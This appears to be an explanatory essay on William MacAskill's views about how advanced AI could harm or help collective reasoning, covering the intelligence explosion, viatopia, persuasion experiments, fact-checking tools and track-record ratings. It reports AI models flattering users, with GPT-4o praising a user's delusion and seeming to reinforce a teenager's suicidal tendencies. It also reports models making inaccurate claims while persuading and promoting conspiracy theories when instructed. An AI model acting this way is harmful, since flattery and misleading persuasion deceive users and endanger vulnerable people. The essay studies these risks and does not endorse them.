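# William MacAskill on AI, collective epistemics and tools for better reasoning

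## MacAskill's starting point: fast change and the need for reflection

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher, expects advanced AI to greatly change how societies form beliefs and make decisions. AI could fill public debate with persuasive falsehoods, but it could also check claims, forecast events and give people in power better advice than they get now. MacAskill thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the harms, and he wants people to start building the helpful tools before the most capable systems arrive.

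MacAskill was an associate professor at Oxford and wrote *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He now works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, where his staff page lists him as a senior research fellow. His focus on AI is fairly recent. In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he co-founded, he said he had doubted that the present is an unusually important time, because technological progress had been steady for a century and any given generation is unlikely to be the pivotal one. He then saw people who reasoned from underlying mechanisms, such as the exponential spread of the coronavirus in early 2020 or the growth in computing power for AI, predict events better than people who relied on long-run averages. He admitted that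 he had tracked this only informally, and that superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting events) did not share many of his new views.

Collective epistemics is the usual name for how well a society as a whole forms true beliefs, corrects its errors and reasons towards decisions. Suppose parents in a town begin to suspect that the tap water is making their children ill. Someone has to test the water and publish the result. Residents have to trust the laboratory enough to act on what it finds, but still ask for a second test if the first looks odd. Then the council has to fix the pipe. Even if every resident is clever, the town could still get it wrong because the laboratory is slow or a rumour reaches people first. AI could help or hinder at any of these steps.

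### A century in a decade

MacAskill's concern with collective epistemics starts from how quickly AI could speed up technological progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, argue that AI able to do research could drive a hundred years of technological progress in ten. The "intelligence explosion" is a very rapid rise in AI capability once AI does much of the research, followed soon after by fast technological change.

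MacAskill and his co-author compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could do the same work, and in early 2025 it was on course to grow at least 25-fold a year. The computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of work done by each unit of computing power was growing about tenfold. While AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once its share is comparable to the human share, total research effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate.

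Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Accounting for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold over those ten years, slightly less than doubling every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that there is no feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. Even then, effort rises fivefold a year, which compounds to roughly ten-million-fold over the decade.

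Slow experiments, drug trials and scarce equipment would hold some fields back. To allow for this, the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still easily meets, and it judges a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. The size of that allowance is an assumption, and someone who thinks physical bottlenecks would slow progress much more will not accept the conclusion. But MacAskill's case about reasoning could hold even if the estimate is well off. It requires events to move faster than people can make decisions about them, and a speed-up of three or four times might be enough for that. His colleague Tom Davidson has since argued, in Forethought's newsletter of November 2026, that the recent evidence for shorter AI timelines also makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

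To show what such a pace would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which actually lasted thirteen days, takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to do it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations and later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the course they took would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks", though this was a guess.

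The trouble comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration. Technology speeds up, while human thought, conversation and learning barely do, and many institutions run on fixed schedules. If everything sped up together, the same people would make the same decisions, just sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the asymmetry with a second version of the thought experiment, in which the century unfolds at its normal pace but every human being is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

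AI advisers could close part of the gap. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill expected companies to hand work to AI quickly and governments to lag because of procurement rules, data privacy and doubts about the legitimacy of giving AI political power. People would still have to absorb the advice. He compared leaders to a medieval king who must move from bows and arrows to atomic weapons while coming to terms with the news that his god does not exist and that he descends from monkeys. MacAskill expects the pace to be too fast and favours slowing it, though the 2025 paper takes no position on whether rapid progress is worse than slow progress.

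### Why reflection matters

Fast change is more of a problem because, in MacAskill's view, people do not know what future they want. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays he wrote partly with Moorhouse, he advises people to act as if they had "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures look like, because so much moral and scientific learning lies ahead. Many of the ideal societies that writers have described since Plato now look dreadful, and MacAskill sees no reason to think that the present generation would do better.

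He also thinks the answer matters a great deal, and illustrates this with rough numbers close to his own views. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and, if it survives, will achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2%. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving futures as good as possible would add the missing 90% with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, which is 36 times as much.

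Those figures depend on the contested premise that only a narrow range of possible futures would be excellent. MacAskill rejects what he calls "easy eutopia", the view many people would hold that a world without poverty, disease and tyranny is already about as good as a world can be. He concedes that if this view were true, his proposals would lose most of their interest, since humanity would probably reach a very good future anyway. He also grants that nobody yet knows how much people can improve the quality of the long-run future, and he calls this the strongest argument against his approach.

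Societies have long been unsure what to aim for, and have mostly managed by trial and error. They pass a bad law, suffer from it and repeal it. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that an intelligence explosion would remove the chance to correct such mistakes. A regime could copy its values into AI systems that never waver, and use those systems to run its army and bureaucracy. Two countries could sign a treaty that AI enforces forever, even if both come to regret it. Whoever first settled other star systems might be able to hold them indefinitely. They write that choices made in the first hectic years might be "unreflective but hard to reverse".

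### From the long reflection to viatopia

MacAskill's earlier response to this problem was the long reflection, an idea he promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe. Then, in a stable world, it would debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be, and make irreversible choices only afterward.

A viatopia is an intermediate society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody in it can yet describe that future. The name means "by way of this place". The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, and there could be others. MacAskill used the word in *Better Futures* and devoted a January 2026 essay to it, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. He no longer wants to assume that the waiting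 period is long, because superintelligence could do so much thinking that the process might take little calendar time.

A footnote to the essay defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This standard is looser than "on track" suggests, because a society with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of a worthless one would just qualify.

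MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two older approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it. Protopians distrust grand visions and fix the most urgent problems one at a time. The futurist Kevin Kelly coined their name, but Karl Popper had earlier called the approach piecemeal engineering. MacAskill compares the choice to that of adventurers lost in the wilderness, who could guess at a path or deal with whatever is running short, but would do better to climb to higher ground and look around.

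In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in April 2026, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether viatopia amounts to more than advice to get into a good position. MacAskill partly accepted the objection, calling viatopia "deliberately a framework concept" for organising thought, but maintained that it still changes what people should do. A utopian with a favourite moral theory might build that theory into a superintelligence and hand over control. A protopian might race ahead because AI could soon cure diseases that kill millions. Someone aiming at viatopia would refuse the first plan and might delay the second if haste raised the risk of locking in something terrible. MacAskill also took up Wiblin's comparison with a constitutional convention. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution set procedures that left later generations free to argue and experiment, rather than establishing a ruling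 family.

The essay's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes two conditions about reasoning. People should be able and motivated to reflect on their values, and a society should arrange its collective deliberation so that better arguments and ideas win out over time. A country could meet either condition without the other. Its citizens might think hard in private while public debate rewards whoever is loudest, or it might have excellent forums that nobody cares to use. The second condition is also hard to check, since people who disagree about ethics tend to disagree about which ethical arguments are better.

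MacAskill himself has doubts about whether people will reflect. He told 80,000 Hours that hardly anyone today spends much time or money on ethical reflection. People hear the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity, agree with them, and carry on as before. Some believers would regard even considering another view as a betrayal, and future technology might let them shield themselves from other views permanently. He is also uncertain where reflection would lead. He thinks the outcome could fall almost anywhere between large parts of humanity converging on one view and all eight billion people ending up with different ones.

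So he relies more on compromise than on everyone reasoning their way to the same answer. Groups with different values could trade, and a minority with the right view could get much of what it wants if the others care about different things. This makes collective epistemics less critical but still important, because somebody has to find the right view and be free to argue for it. This is one reason he opposes concentrating power among a few people, even as a way through a dangerous period. He argues that a single ruler probably has mistaken values and is less likely than other people to correct them, since reflection tends to come from dealing with others.

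### Epistemic disruption

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "epistemic disruption" for AI's large effects, good and bad, on individual and collective reasoning. They list it among the "grand challenges" of an intelligence explosion, alongside new weapons and AI-enabled autocracy. It is especially important because a society that reasons better will handle the other challenges better, including any nobody has foreseen.

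They judge that AI's impact on reasoning will be mixed but will "likely be positive overall", though they attach no probability to this. The harms they list are mass persuasion, a defensive refusal to listen to any argument, contagious ideologies and neglect of important new ideas. The benefits would come from AI that checks facts and arguments, forecasts events and advises on hard decisions. Their most general reason for expecting a positive impact is that users in an open and competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models, so developers will supply them. They say this preference is an assumption, and it is open to doubt because people also enjoy hearing that they are right.

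Even if the assumption holds, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for acting early rather than waiting for a good outcome, because AI might be able to distort a society's reasoning before anyone can use AI to repair it. They want to reduce the harms and strengthen the benefits while both are still taking shape.

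## How AI could damage a society's reasoning

### Super-persuasion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Advertisers learn quickly which messages work, so they can keep improving them. Once AI can write fluent arguments for false claims and aim them at a narrow audience, anyone could have the equivalent of an army of top lawyers, lobbyists and marketers. People with weak defences would then believe more false things. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this super-persuasion. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill adds that very strong persuasive abilities could give power to whoever used them first.

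Researchers have tested AI's persuasiveness mostly through conversations about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. Averaged across the versions tested, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

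Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. By the researchers' trend line, ten times more computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear, added less than half a point on average.

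The team also tried a cheap way to make a model more persuasive. At each turn the model drafted at least twelve replies, and a second model picked the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Small models of this kind can often run on a laptop, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that "anyone" could have a skilled advocate looks reasonable.

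The models persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, whether or not they were true. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Lying did not seem to help in itself. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, but a campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to remove them.

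A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested leading models against debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

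| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

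AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions, which participants could sign by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Talking to the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting them to act on their views matters in politics, but it differs from the spread of false belief that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

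These results are still some way from super-persuasion. The experiments mostly concerned ordinary policy positions that a reasonable person might hold, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Participants were paid to engage with the AI, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, many voters would leave the chat, and both sides could use AI.

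The effects also fade. When the 2026 team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A shift of 1.9 points from a single conversation could still matter in a close vote, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. The experiments cannot show what effect years of chatbot use would have.

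### Stubbornness against persuasion

If AI can argue well for any view, people may reasonably decide to stop trusting arguments. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this stubbornness against persuasion. They note that people often keep their ethical and political beliefs even when they cannot think of a counterargument. AI would give them a better excuse, because it could have written an equally convincing argument for the opposite conclusion. Deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) already provide a similar excuse. Someone who knows about them can dismiss an embarrassing photograph of a favourite politician, even if it is real. So a propaganda campaign could do harm even if it never changed anyone's mind, because people would also stop listening to AI when its output was true and useful.

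Some evidence suggests that people dislike the idea of political persuasion by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of a campaign's outreach. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether it used a human or a chatbot. Respondents judged the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. Open attempts to persuade had similar effects, whether a human or a chatbot made them.

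But these people were judging a conversation they had only read about, and they might react differently in a real one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written does not make it less persuasive, so people may disapprove of AI persuasion and still be persuaded by it. The survey also does not show the broader distrust of arguments that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear, which would extend to good arguments from any source.

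Remedies for super-persuasion can worsen stubbornness, and vice versa. Suppose a voter hears 100 factual claims from chatbots and, as in the 2025 experiments, 81 of them are accurate. If she trusts AI, she believes all 100, including the 19 that are false. If a public campaign teaches her to distrust it, she rejects the false claims but also the accurate ones. A campaign to restore her trust would lead her to believe both again.

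She would do better if she could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but participants in the 2026 experiments mostly could not. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. General warnings about AI are therefore a poor substitute for help in judging particular claims. In the town with the suspect tap water, residents who had learned to ignore anything written by AI would not believe an AI-written false rumour about lead, but they would also ignore an AI system that had found lead in the laboratory's data.

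### Too much information and too many arguments

In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill warns that an intelligence explosion could produce new information and ideas faster than human decision-makers can absorb them. Even if all of the information were accurate, they could still decide badly. For example, a health minister might receive a sound analysis of a new drug on Monday, learn on Wednesday that a better drug has replaced it, and have to decide on Friday whether to build a factory for the first one.

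MacAskill also worries that AI could produce sophisticated-seeming arguments for many more claims, including false ones, and that people would not know which AI systems to trust. A careful forty-page report used to be at least weak evidence that someone competent had spent weeks on the question. If AI can write an equally polished report for any conclusion in a minute, a minister can't judge the report by its polish. She has to check the argument herself, which she has no time to do, or rely on the reputation of whoever supplied it.

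The persuasion experiments give a small-scale example of this. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than a listener could look up while chatting. When the researchers slowed it down, the number fell to about 12 and it lost its advantage over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, fast replies may have left people less chance to think of objections, and that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data don't show which explanation is right. People may also simply have learned more and changed their minds for good reasons, at least where the claims were accurate.

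Overload can also make people more stubborn. When someone faces ten plausible arguments on each side of a question and cannot check any of them, it is easy to keep the opinion he started with.

### Viral ideologies

Harmful ideas can spread without propagandists. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to the false belief that Jews murdered Christians for their blood, which lasted for centuries, and to the belief in witches, which led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Fascism was defeated by war rather than by argument. Some ideologies also persist because they teach followers to ignore or reinterpret contrary evidence. If a sect teaches that all critics are agents of the devil, its members will see each new criticism as confirmation of their beliefs.

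According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, practical consequences have put some limit on false beliefs in the past. Farmers who plant at the wrong time because they are wrong about the seasons will go hungry, and their neighbours will notice. If AI and robots grow the food, the village will eat well whatever it believes. The limit would weaken most in a rich and highly automated society, which an intelligence explosion could produce.

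AI could also speed up the search for ideas that spread. People have always changed slogans and stories as they passed them on, and the catchiest versions survived. AI could generate thousands of versions, test them and keep the most contagious, perhaps faster than critics could respond. The 2025 method of drafting a dozen replies and picking the most persuasive is a modest example of this search. It added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of the openly available models and only about 0.6 to the leading commercial ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues selected for changes in one listener's opinion. They did not measure whether listeners passed the idea on, which is also necessary for an ideology to go viral.

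The historical examples also cast doubt on how well survival pressure corrects false beliefs. Europeans believed in witches at a time when a bad harvest could kill them. One reason may be that the belief harmed the accused much more than the believers. Practical failure corrects beliefs about planting much better than beliefs about enemies, heretics or the afterlife. If so, automation would remove a safeguard that was already weak against the most dangerous ideologies, and the greater danger may be AI's ability to search for contagious ideas.

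### Ignoring important new truths

A society could also fail to change its mind when it should. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI-driven research could uncover truths as disruptive as heliocentrism or the theory of evolution. Some could be "crucial considerations", ideas important enough to require a major change of plan. Taking such ideas seriously could be destabilising, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think the bigger risk may be not taking them seriously enough. Institutions are slow, powerful people benefit from existing methods, and a public tired of AI persuasion may not want to hear another surprising argument.

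MacAskill gives an example that does not depend on AI. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he argues that decades of research have identified voting methods far better than the common one, in which each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. Yet the only major institutions he knows of that have made much use of this research have adopted instant-runoff voting, which he says is not well regarded either. He thinks this is because a new voting method changes who holds power, so the people who could introduce it often have reason not to.

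He expects something similar with the moral status of AI systems. If some of them came to deserve rights, admitting it would lose money for the companies that own them, and he thinks the companies would train the systems not to ask for rights. The public might then never hear the case for AI rights from the systems themselves.

Slowness is also useful, because most radical new ideas are wrong, and a government that rebuilt its policies around every impressive AI argument would be vulnerable to super-persuasion. A good society would have to resist most new ideas but quickly recognise the few that matter. Nobody has measured how well societies do this, so the case that slowness is harmful relies much more on historical analogy than the case for super-persuasion does.

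### Will competition favour honest AI?

The market will reward honest models, as MacAskill and Moorhouse hope, only if users notice when a model misleads them and care enough to switch. The users also have to be the ones who choose the model.

Users can often notice errors in practical work, as when a programmer's code does not run. Claims about immigration or tax policy are harder to check, and in the 2026 experiments false claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot. Newer versions of a model can also be less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for political positions, the share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version than for the August 2024 version. Both versions were instructed to persuade, so this may not reflect their behaviour in ordinary use. But a political campaign paying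 for a model would give it the same kind of instructions, because the campaign would want votes whether or not voters ended up better informed.

Users may also prefer a model that misleads them pleasantly. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, became a public issue in 2025 because of GPT-4o. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalled that after one update the model would praise users for their insight when they wrote that the FBI was talking to them through their televisions. He also mentioned a severely depressed teenager whose suicidal tendencies ChatGPT seemed to reinforce over a long period. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, thought the panic over sycophancy was "sort of justified", because people enjoy praise and the market might never correct the problem. MacAskill said he had "absolutely" been worried too.

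But MacAskill thought users wanted more than flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users protested. MacAskill read many of the complaints and concluded that people mainly missed something that had acted like a friend. A friend can be warm and still disagree, so a company might be able to satisfy these users without flattering them. His reading was informal, however, and users who liked the flattery might not have called it flattery. He also found flattery in other products, and said he skipped the first paragraph of answers from Google's Gemini because it was so full of praise.

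MacAskill expects companies to remove the worst cases of sycophancy but fears that milder ones will remain, such as a model that gently reinforces a user's political bias. The market is least likely to correct these milder cases because they are harder for users to notice. A user can see that something is wrong when a chatbot endorses a delusion, but one that agrees that her party has the better economic policy may just seem well informed.

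MacAskill and Tom Davidson's *The importance of AI character* (2026) is less reassuring about competition than the 2025 paper was. It discusses the dispositions that developers give their models, such as honesty and a willingness to push back, and lists sycophantic AI among the things that competition might produce. It also argues that competition leaves developers considerable freedom, because companies with quite different models can all succeed and an intelligence explosion might move too fast for the market to punish choices that cost only a little profit. There might even be just one leading company at the crucial time, with no close rival to lose customers to.

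MacAskill and Davidson use this freedom to argue that work on AI character is worthwhile, since the market will not undo every improvement. But the same freedom weakens the earlier reassurance, because market pressure too weak to force companies to build AI that flatters users is also too weak to make them build AI that advises users honestly. Early choices could also last, because users come to expect what they are used to.

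In the interview, MacAskill said a chatbot could respond to someone with an ethical dilemma by telling them to do whatever feels right, declining to advise, setting out what different people have argued, or helping them work through the considerations. He thought these responses were "basically a wash" commercially, even though they could lead users to quite different views.

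## Tools for checking claims, forecasting and giving advice

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill uses the term "deliberative AI" for applications that help people reason, forecast, reflect and decide. Some of these applications would give the voter who hears 100 claims from chatbots a way to tell the 81 accurate ones from the rest.

### Checking facts and arguments

Fact-checking organisations have little influence on what people believe. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, this is because few people use or trust them, not because evidence is hard to find. Someone can also accept a correction to one claim and still hold the political view that the claim supported.

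MacAskill and Moorhouse take Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, as a partial model. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note only if people across the political spectrum find it helpful. The note appears under the post itself, so readers don't have to look for it.

AI systems now write some of these notes, while humans still rate them. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of an AI writer's notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes. But raters judged only 1% of the AI's notes unhelpful, compared with 4% of the human ones. Fewer people rated the AI's notes because of when it submitted them, which put it at a disadvantage because X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling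 Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported 86% growth in the notes that X shows widely. Most of the AI's successful notes were on posts where no human had proposed one.

With AI writing so many notes, volunteers' ratings are now in short supply. In the field test, the typical successful human note took about six hours to be rated helpful and the typical AI note more than seven, by which time a viral post may have reached most of its audience. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), which MacAskill commented on but did not write, suggests that AI could predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful and display them before the ratings arrive. It also proposes extending the system to the whole web, at a cost of roughly one to ten cents per short post. The predictions could easily go wrong on breaking news, where human note-writers still do especially well. Requiring broad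 agreement will also keep some accurate notes hidden because one side dislikes them.

Checking arguments is harder than checking facts. A newspaper might report that tests found lead "in homes across the town" when they found it in three homes out of 900. The sentence is true but misleading. *Design Sketches* describes software that would highlight such sentences and explain the problem in a line. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. If the software makes five AI queries per sentence and each uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour of reading takes three million tokens. At 2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Few readers would pay this, but a newspaper could pay for a single check that serves all its readers.

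### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

MacAskill and Moorhouse also hope that people will talk through difficult issues with AI, which does not lose patience as people do on social media. They cite *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then spent about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. The debate reduced belief by about 20%. In the first of the two studies, 27% of those who debated the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The reduction had not faded two months later, whereas the effect of political persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had fallen by more than half after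 one month.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause of this effect by removing features of the dialogue one at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the drop was only 3.8 points. None of the other changes clearly weakened the effect. These included warning participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, presenting the exchange as a debate and halving the length of the replies. The comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so these features may still matter a little. In a second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons achieved about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

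Encouragingly, even participants who trusted AI much less than average lowered their belief by an estimated 10.7 points more than the control group. Dialogues also help while a story is still developing. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), dialogues cut belief in conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk by about seven points relative to an unrelated conversation. A fixed list of information cut it by only about one point.

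The same models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed AI models to argue for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
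|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Participants thought GPT-4o's arguments were stronger when it was promoting the theory, so judging the arguments' quality did not protect them. But after a second conversation corrected the false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. Developers can also build models that resist such instructions. When told to promote conspiracies, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points.

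The accuracy instruction removed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's ability to mislead. The rest seems to come from true facts that the model selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Software that checks claims one at a time would pass most of these facts, which strengthens the case for checking whole arguments. The instruction also protects people only if whoever runs the model includes it, and a propagandist would leave it out.

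### Reliability tracking

In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a system that would rate public figures on their track records. It would collect a person's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, compare each with what happened, and combine the results into a public rating. They suggest starting with the predictions of well-known pundits.

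Suppose an economist on television makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and six come true. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Each correct prediction adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and each wrong one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3, so the average is 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25. The economist is poorly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. If she had said 60% each time, she would have scored 0.24, slightly better than always saying 50%.

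A pundit could game the score by making only easy predictions, such as that the sun will rise. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answer the same or equally hard questions, which pundits rarely do. *Design Sketches* suggests also rating how interesting people's claims are and recording who deletes old statements. For vague claims, it proposes averaging the score over the plausible interpretations. It expects a track record to cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars per person, but warns that people with bad ratings may attack the system or sue.

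MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most of the benefit to come from changed incentives, not from readers looking up the ratings. If a minister knows that software will check her speech within minutes and add the result to her record, she has a reason not to mislead anyone. That would also benefit people who have never heard of the system. *Design Sketches* compares these incentives to those around corruption. Liars do well where lying is so common that nobody bothers to punish it, but not where most people are honest and punish the lies they notice. Making claims easy to check might move a society from the first condition to the second.

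Some indirect evidence suggests that reputation restrains what people say. In their study of AI that promotes conspiracies, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a mock social media post before and after talking with the AI, and to say how likely they were to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, that share rose by less than nine points, although private belief had moved about as far as in the first case. The researchers think people may be more careful in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputations.

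A public rating would hurt speakers who are wrong only if their audiences care about accuracy. Investors would probably care about a company's record, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest selling ratings to them. A commentator whose followers want loyalty or entertainment would lose little from a bad rating.

*Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds two concerns. Forecasters might copy people with good records instead of thinking for themselves, so that one person's mistake spreads to others. Someone could also build up a good record and exploit it later by making a false prediction when it would be most useful to them.

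### Forecasts, plans and negotiations

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make well-calibrated forecasts that are better than the best humans'. They would like a public platform, which they call "ambient superforecasting", where anyone could ask an important question and receive a probability. A related tool for scenario planning would estimate the consequences of different choices. The council of the town with the suspect tap water might learn that lead has a 70% chance of exceeding the legal limit next winter if the council waits, and a 15% chance if it replaces the oldest pipes.

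Forecasts like these are the most useful for making decisions but also the hardest to score. Once the council replaces the pipes, nobody will know whether the 70% was right. The best available check would be to compare the AI's forecasts for many similar towns with what happened in the ones that waited. Long-range forecasts are also hard to score, since a model can build a track record within months on questions about next month but not on questions about 2050. If events speed up as much as MacAskill expects, even a good record may become a poor guide to future accuracy, because the world will have changed.

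AI could also help people reach agreements. A negotiation with ten issues and five options for each has nearly ten million possible outcomes, far more than diplomats could discuss. An AI facilitator could privately ask each party about its priorities and then search for a package that all can accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI delegates could tell each other their clients' secrets, agree on a deal and then forget everything except its terms.

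Community Notes offers some evidence that AI can find wording that people with different views accept. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a system that reads all the notes proposed for a post, drafts new ones and picks the draft that a simulated jury with diverse views would most likely call helpful. Contributors rated these notes significantly more helpful than the best human notes. The review also covers a study of over 800 people in which contributors who had an AI model argue with their drafts were more likely to write high-quality notes. This success may not extend to treaties, because negotiators have to make concessions and often gain by hiding what they would accept, whereas people give up nothing by calling a note helpful.

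### Will trust carry over?

Many of the questions that matter most to MacAskill, especially ethical ones, have no agreed answer to check against. He and Moorhouse hope that AI will earn trust in fields where people can verify its answers, such as forecasting and mathematics, and that this trust will then extend to more controversial subjects.

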